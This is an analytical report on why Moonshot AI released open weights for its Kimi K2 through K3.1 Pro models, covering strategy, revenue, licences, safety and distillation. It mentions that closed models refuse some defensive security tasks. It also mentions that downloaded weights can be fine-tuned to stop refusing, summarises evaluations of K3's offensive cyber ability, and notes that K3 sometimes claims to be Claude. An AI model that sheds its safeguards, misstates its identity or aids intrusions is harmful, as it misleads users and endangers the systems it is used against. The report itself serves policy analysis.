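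DeepSeek also provided a precedent, having gained users, prestige and job applicants by publishing a strong model. ChinaTalk thought its success was probably an important proof of concept for other Chinese AI founders. Wong wrote that DeepSeek had shown "the path we all believed in" to be viable, and that Moonshot's only regret was not having opened that path first. That is a generous description of Moonshot's past, given what Yang had said in 2024, but it may be accurate about the engineers. One member of the algorithm team told Liu that "in a way, DeepSeek saved us", and that its rise had excited him rather than frightened him.

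DeepSeek had shown that giving away a model could make a company famous, but not that it could financially support a company like Moonshot, whose investors expected a return. DeepSeek had the backing of a hedge fund and had turned down outside investors.

It is also unclear how much this influenced the decision. Liu did not interview the founders, and noted that no outsider knew what they had discussed. The company's only condition on the article was a request to "protect everyone", which led Liu to avoid sensitive questions.

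Another explanation is limited computing power. Since 2022, American export controls have restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. A company with a closed model can serve only as many people as its own or rented computers can handle. If it publishes the weights, hosting companies can serve the model on computers they have already paid for, and the developer can still sell subscriptions and API access. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, called this "an amplifying effect" in an interview for *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

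Releasing the weights may also have saved Moonshot computing power by letting other companies serve the model to customers. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up the vast majority of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote a huge amount of theirs to research (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). If that was true at Alibaba, which runs its own cloud business, a start-up like Moonshot had even more reason to let others do some of the serving.

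Chan was talking about Kimi K3, however, and he did not think the chip shortage fully explained why Chinese companies published weights. The shortage explanation fits K3 well, because Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling it. The evidence is thinner for K2. The AI search company Perplexity quickly announced plans to train K2 further and offer it to its own users, so outside hosting did extend K2's reach. But Wong cited a shortage of people, not computers, and Moonshot was offering K2 for free in its own app. Scarce computing power was probably a stronger reason for Moonshot to keep releasing weights in 2026 than to start in 2025.

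### Kimi k1.5 and R1

Moonshot had already seen one of its strong closed models get little notice. On 20 January 2025, it announced the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, publishing a technical report but keeping the weights private. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and R1 became famous around the world. Both companies reported scores close to those of OpenAI's o1, and k1.5 could also handle images, which R1 could not.

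The contrast between the receptions of R1 and k1.5 is the best evidence for Wong's claim about recognition, since the two models had similar scores and launch dates. It suggests that a good closed model from a Chinese start-up could easily go unnoticed, at least next to a good open one. Researchers could download R1, test it and build on it, but they mostly had to rely on Moonshot's own claims about k1.5.

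The comparison can't isolate the effect of releasing the weights because too much else differed. R1 scored slightly higher on some tests, including the AIME 2024 competition mathematics problems, where DeepSeek reported 79.8% and Moonshot 77.5%. R1's API was also very cheap, and news of how little DeepSeek had spent on training drew attention from investors and journalists who had no interest in downloading a model.

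DeepSeek's free app matters even more, because most of the people who installed it had no use for the weights, and a closed R1 in the same app might have won over many of them. Kimi was also free, but its users were mainly in China, while DeepSeek's app spread worldwide. The app's growth alone therefore doesn't show that openness made R1 popular, though developers' enthusiasm probably helped bring the model to the public's attention.

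Open weights did not guarantee a sensation either. DeepSeek's release of V3 in December 2024 caused far less excitement than R1, and Moonshot's own small open models made far less of an impression than K2. An investor quoted by Zhang (2025) saw the difference between Moonshot's models as one of quality, calling k1.5 "exploration" and K2 a sign of "technical maturity". Openness probably multiplies the attention a model gets when people already have a reason to care about it. Wong was probably right that a closed K2 would have attracted less notice, but we can't tell from k1.5 how much less.

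### Did Yang change his mind?

In 2024, Yang held that leaders keep their models closed and laggards may open theirs. In a panel discussion translated by ChinaTalk, Li Hang, a researcher at ByteDance, endorsed a similar view from Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive. In Shum's view, the best company would not open its models, and neither would the second-best if it wanted to catch up, but the third and fourth might do so to gain some advantage.

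By that logic, Moonshot could change its strategy without changing its beliefs. In early 2024 Yang was planning for Moonshot to become a leader. By July 2025 Kimi had lost ground in China, and K2 still trailed Claude Opus 4 at fixing software bugs. Under his rule, one would expect Moonshot to open K2 in that position.

K2 was a leader among open models, but Moonshot was still behind by Yang's global standard. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called K2 the best open model available "by a clear margin". That would be hard to reconcile with Yang's rule if the rule had been about competition among Chinese start-ups. Yang had told Tencent News, however, that any AGI company would have to be global, and that he did not want to build "China's" version of anything.

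Yang's view of user data probably did change, and there were early signs of this in his 2024 interviews. While still arguing for a data flywheel, he said in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin* that by 2025 or 2026 models might do most of their computation on data they had generated themselves, and he named improvement without human data as one of Moonshot's next two milestones. In January 2025, according to Liu, he opened a conversation with a job candidate by saying that "reinforcement learning is the future". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does, as K2 did in its training with simulated users and tools.

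A company that can generate much of its own training data loses less when people run its model elsewhere. This weakens one of the main reasons to keep the weights private, whether or not the company is in the lead. Yang could therefore have become more comfortable with releasing weights while still believing that a leading company should not.

Moonshot's later releases do not settle why it opened its models. It also released the weights of K2 Thinking, K2.5 and, in July 2026, K3. By then it had more customers than it could serve, so a need for attention no longer explains much. Krywko reported that K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Moonshot's own tests, but not Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert estimated that the gap to the leading closed or American models had shrunk from between six and nine months to perhaps three to five. If Moonshot had planned to close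 its models as soon as they became competitive, K3 would have been a natural one to start with.

Moonshot did, however, attach more conditions to K3. The licence requires a separate agreement from any hosting company whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds US$20 million over 12 months. Willison noted that Moonshot no longer called it a modified MIT licence. As its models became more valuable, Moonshot kept publishing the weights but became less willing to let large competitors profit from them freely. This looks like a compromise between Yang's newer argument about reach and his older one about giving away an advantage. Moonshot has not yet had to choose between them, because it has never had the world's leading model.

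## How observers judged the change

Early observers compared K2 with DeepSeek's R1. KrASIA's *Is Kimi K2 strong enough to spark China's next "DeepSeek moment"?* reported that the science journal *Nature* had described K2 as "another DeepSeek moment", and agreed that K2, like DeepSeek, was capable, cheap and open. Moonshot's API charged US$0.56 per million input tokens and US$2.24 per million output tokens for K2, over 80% less than the US$3 and US$15 that Anthropic charged for Claude 4 Sonnet.

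Nathan Lambert took K2 as evidence that DeepSeek's success was not a fluke. In Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, he wrote that a second Chinese company could now compete with the leading American developers, and he expected others to follow wherever talented researchers had enough computing power. K2 outperformed DeepSeek V3 with only slightly more training text, and it used fewer weights per token. Lambert concluded that chip restrictions would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. He expected less public excitement than DeepSeek's R1 had drawn in January, partly because R1 had been the first model whose reasoning ordinary users could see.

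Tony Peng, who writes the newsletter Recode China AI, told The Wire China that Moonshot had lost momentum after DeepSeek's rise and regained it with K2. He credited K2's cost-effectiveness and its promise for agentic work, and did not mention the open weights. He also expected K2 to win customers from Anthropic, which had just prohibited sales to Chinese companies, though the ban would have helped any good Chinese coding model, open or closed.

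### Doubts in 2025

Even favourable coverage didn't predict that K2 would restore Kimi's place among consumers. KrASIA wrote that the Chinese consumer market had narrowed to Doubao, Yuanbao and Alibaba's Quark. It also found K2's answers wordy and its code worse than Claude's, and noted complaints about a slow, unstable API. It saw an early sign of recovery in June, when traffic to Kimi's website rose by 30%, but K2 can't explain that rise because it came out in July. By August Kimi had 50 million users across its website and app, according to Aicpb.com figures cited by The Wire China. Aicpb.com's January count for Doubao's app alone was much higher.

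K2's lead among open models looked fragile too. On 30 July, less than three weeks after the release, Willison wrote that the best open-weight models now came from Chinese developers, and named Alibaba's Qwen team and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) alongside Moonshot. In November he quoted Lambert as saying that many Chinese companies had come close to the best open models in only six months. Lambert thought the question for them was now whether they could offer something people wanted.

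K2 Thinking, the reasoning model Moonshot released that month, put the company narrowly ahead again. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It solved 56.2% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.8% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.

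CAISI also found that few people had downloaded K2 Thinking. After a month, its downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were 10% of R1's total at the same age and less than 5% of the total for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model this large, because a hosting company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. But R1 was also far too big for an ordinary computer, so the comparison with R1 suggests that K2 Thinking attracted much less interest.

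### Commercial results

Sales gave Moonshot a stronger case for the change. In an internal letter late in 2025, Yang wrote that overseas API revenue had quadrupled since November and that the number of paying users was growing by more than 170% a month. On 27 January 2026, the company released K2.5, which could handle images as well as text. Cheng reported in *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad* that Moonshot had told investors its overseas revenue had passed its domestic revenue and its paying users worldwide had quadrupled within days of the launch.

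These figures show growth rates rather than amounts, and Moonshot was starting from a low base. Cheng reported that Moonshot had begun to make money from K2 only in October. This presumably refers to subscriptions, since the company had charged for the API from the start. A total that grows by 170% a month is about seven times as large after two months, and few established businesses could grow that fast.

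Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and drew so many customers that it stopped taking new subscriptions on 19 July. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) reported that the launch had also set off a sell-off in Chinese AI stocks. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter review, *On Kimi K3*, cited a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had told investors it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months.

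K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, in which a developer trains a finished base model on particular tasks. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its overall index, where Opus 5.5 led with 58 and the best models from OpenAI and Google had 53. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before. Moonshot published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) used Artificial Analysis's scores to estimate that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly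 available closed models.

### How much openness explains

Low prices explain K2's success better than they explain K3's. Moonshot charged US$3 per million input tokens and US$15 per million output tokens for K3, the same prices Anthropic had charged for Claude 4 Sonnet a year earlier. Willison noted Artificial Analysis's finding that K3 cost US$0.94 per task, about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 but close to the US$1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at these prices, demand for K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's computers.

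The timing also limits how much of the demand for K3 its open weights can explain. Moonshot ran out of capacity eight days before it published the weights, so subscribers at that point were paying for a model that only Moonshot could host. The promise of open weights and the reputation of earlier releases may have attracted some of them, but many would probably have signed up for a closed K3.

Openness brought Moonshot business partners that a closed model might not have. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on K2.5. Lambert argued in Interconnects that Chinese developers originally opened their models because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, above all in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Dean Ball, a former White House official now at OpenAI, argued that these developers also knew that "very few people would pay for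 sub-frontier models from China".

Alibaba provides a rough test of Ball's claim. It kept its Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May 2026, then in July announced open weights for the next version. Mowshowitz thought the closed approach had failed because Alibaba's models were not good enough to compete with other closed ones. According to Willison, the technology analyst Ben Thompson suspected that Alibaba changed course because Xi Jinping had encouraged open source in a recent speech. If Mowshowitz is right, a Chinese developer slightly behind the frontier gains a good deal from publishing its weights. Judging by Moonshot's own record, foreign developers probably tried its models because they were open and paid for them because of their quality and price.

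### How open the models are

KrASIA called K2 "truly open-source", which is wrong, strictly speaking. Willison had objected to the license condition requiring very large commercial users to display K2's name. Lambert agreed in Interconnects that this conflicted with open-source principles, but considered it only "somewhat annoying" and easy to comply with.

Missing information matters more to researchers. The European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-funded database that compares how much developers disclose, links to the weights of K2-Base and K2 Thinking but lists no sources for their training data. According to the index, Moonshot published code for parts of the training process, such as its custom optimizer, but not for the whole pipeline. Developers can therefore run K2 and train it further, but they can't rebuild it or check what data it was trained on.

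K3 was less open than K2. *Data Points*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported in *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* that the weights had arrived as promised but with a restrictive licence. K2's licence required attribution once a product earned US$20 million a month, whereas K3's requires a hosting company to reach an agreement with Moonshot at a twelfth of that revenue. The threshold counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so the requirement applies to every large cloud company.

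Willison gave Moonshot credit for describing K3 as "open weight" rather than open source. He also found seven companies already offering it on the day of the release, so the licence had not prevented outside hosting. Most of them charged the same price as Moonshot, and hosting had not made K3 noticeably cheaper. David Manheim, an AI policy researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, attributed such prices to the cost of computing, which a host has to pay even when the weights are free.

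### The safety objection

A licence can restrain a cloud company, but it will not stop a criminal who has downloaded the model's weights. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone with the weights can run the model in private and train it to stop refusing, and the developer can't recall them. On the day Moonshot released K2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model for more safety tests. Interconnects quoted him as explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

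Mowshowitz applied this objection to K3 shortly before its weights came out. He wrote that Moonshot had said almost nothing about risks or mitigations in its launch post, that testers had found no visible safeguards against misuse, and that Moonshot had not submitted K3 to the White House's voluntary 30-day review. He added that safeguards would have been a poor defence anyway, because users could remove them. Still, he put the chance that people would regret the release at only about 10%, and the chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake at about 2%. He was much more worried about an open model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which he thought could put together large cyberattacks on its own. He expected an open model that capable by the end of the year unless the Chinese government intervened.

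CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3 before Moonshot released its weights and reported that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, scored 24%. K3 did not run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in about 20.

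UK AISI and CAISI also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone gave it access and told it to, though the simulation had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path to a complete attack. The results support Mowshowitz's view that K3 poses a modest danger, far less than Mythos does.

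Moonshot openly addressed the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want its open releases to push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" any further, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company had noticed that this ability rose steadily during post-training, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both from the version it meant to release.

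Moonshot then compared models trained with and without this material on its own test, which gives the model three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved only 33.3%. Filtering removed about a sixth of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3.

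Maier praised Moonshot for publishing a rare comparison, but thought the reduction was smaller than the announcement implied. Outsiders can now test the released model but can't repeat the comparison without the unfiltered version.

The principle is also weaker than it may sound. Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that rule, the permitted level of danger rises whenever a closed model improves, even if its developer blocks most attempts to use it for hacking. The Kimi team had hinted in November 2025 that it might keep a more dangerous model closed. A year later it had a model far better at hacking than K3, and chose to reduce that model's abilities and publish it.

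In defence of open weights, Moonshot said that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, AsiaOne reported. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised the White House, cited a defensive task that K3 carried out but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused. Mowshowitz accepted that such refusals were a real drawback, but thought them unavoidable if a developer could not risk letting attacks through.

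Lambert went further in Interconnects, where he judged that releasing Mythos itself as an open-weight model would do relatively minor harm. This is his clearest disagreement with Mowshowitz. He also argued that an American ban would backfire, because attackers abroad would keep using Chinese models while American defenders had only closed ones that refuse many security tasks. He wrote that open models would eventually reach every important level of capability, so governments should use the months before then to measure the risks and prepare.

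Lambert did not defend every possible release, however. He thought an open model alone at the frontier would pose serious risks, and that it was safer for closed models to stay several months ahead. Mowshowitz opposed a general ban on Chinese open models but was willing to consider keeping them out of critical infrastructure. K3.1 Pro has made this argument more pressing, since Raschka estimates that closed models are now about three months ahead.

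### The accusation of copying

American officials questioned how Moonshot had caught up. In July 2026 the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, Constantin reported. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, also accused it of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

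K3's behaviour provides some evidence of distillation. One tester quoted by Mowshowitz found that it identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. Another found that, like Claude, it rated an AI bubble as less likely to burst when the question was about investing in Anthropic. Claude's writing is common online, so neither result proves deliberate copying. It was nevertheless clear to Mowshowitz that distillation was part of the explanation for K3 but not close to all of it. The researcher Gavin Leech guessed that it accounted for about 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains.

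Lambert gave distillation even less weight. He wrote in Interconnects that, judging by K3, it had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Moonshot had also made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's and the model nearly three times as large, neither of which required outputs from anyone else's models.

Officials and people in the industry also disagree about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington saw it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

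If the American official is right, Moonshot's progress depends on closed developers staying ahead, because a company can't distil a model that does not yet exist. Moonshot could then follow the leaders closely but not overtake them. Thompson doubted that anyone could stop distillation, since it consists of sending a model ordinary requests. According to Willison, Thompson proposed that the United States forbid terms of service that ban distillation, at least when American companies do it. American developers of open models could then use the same method as their Chinese rivals.
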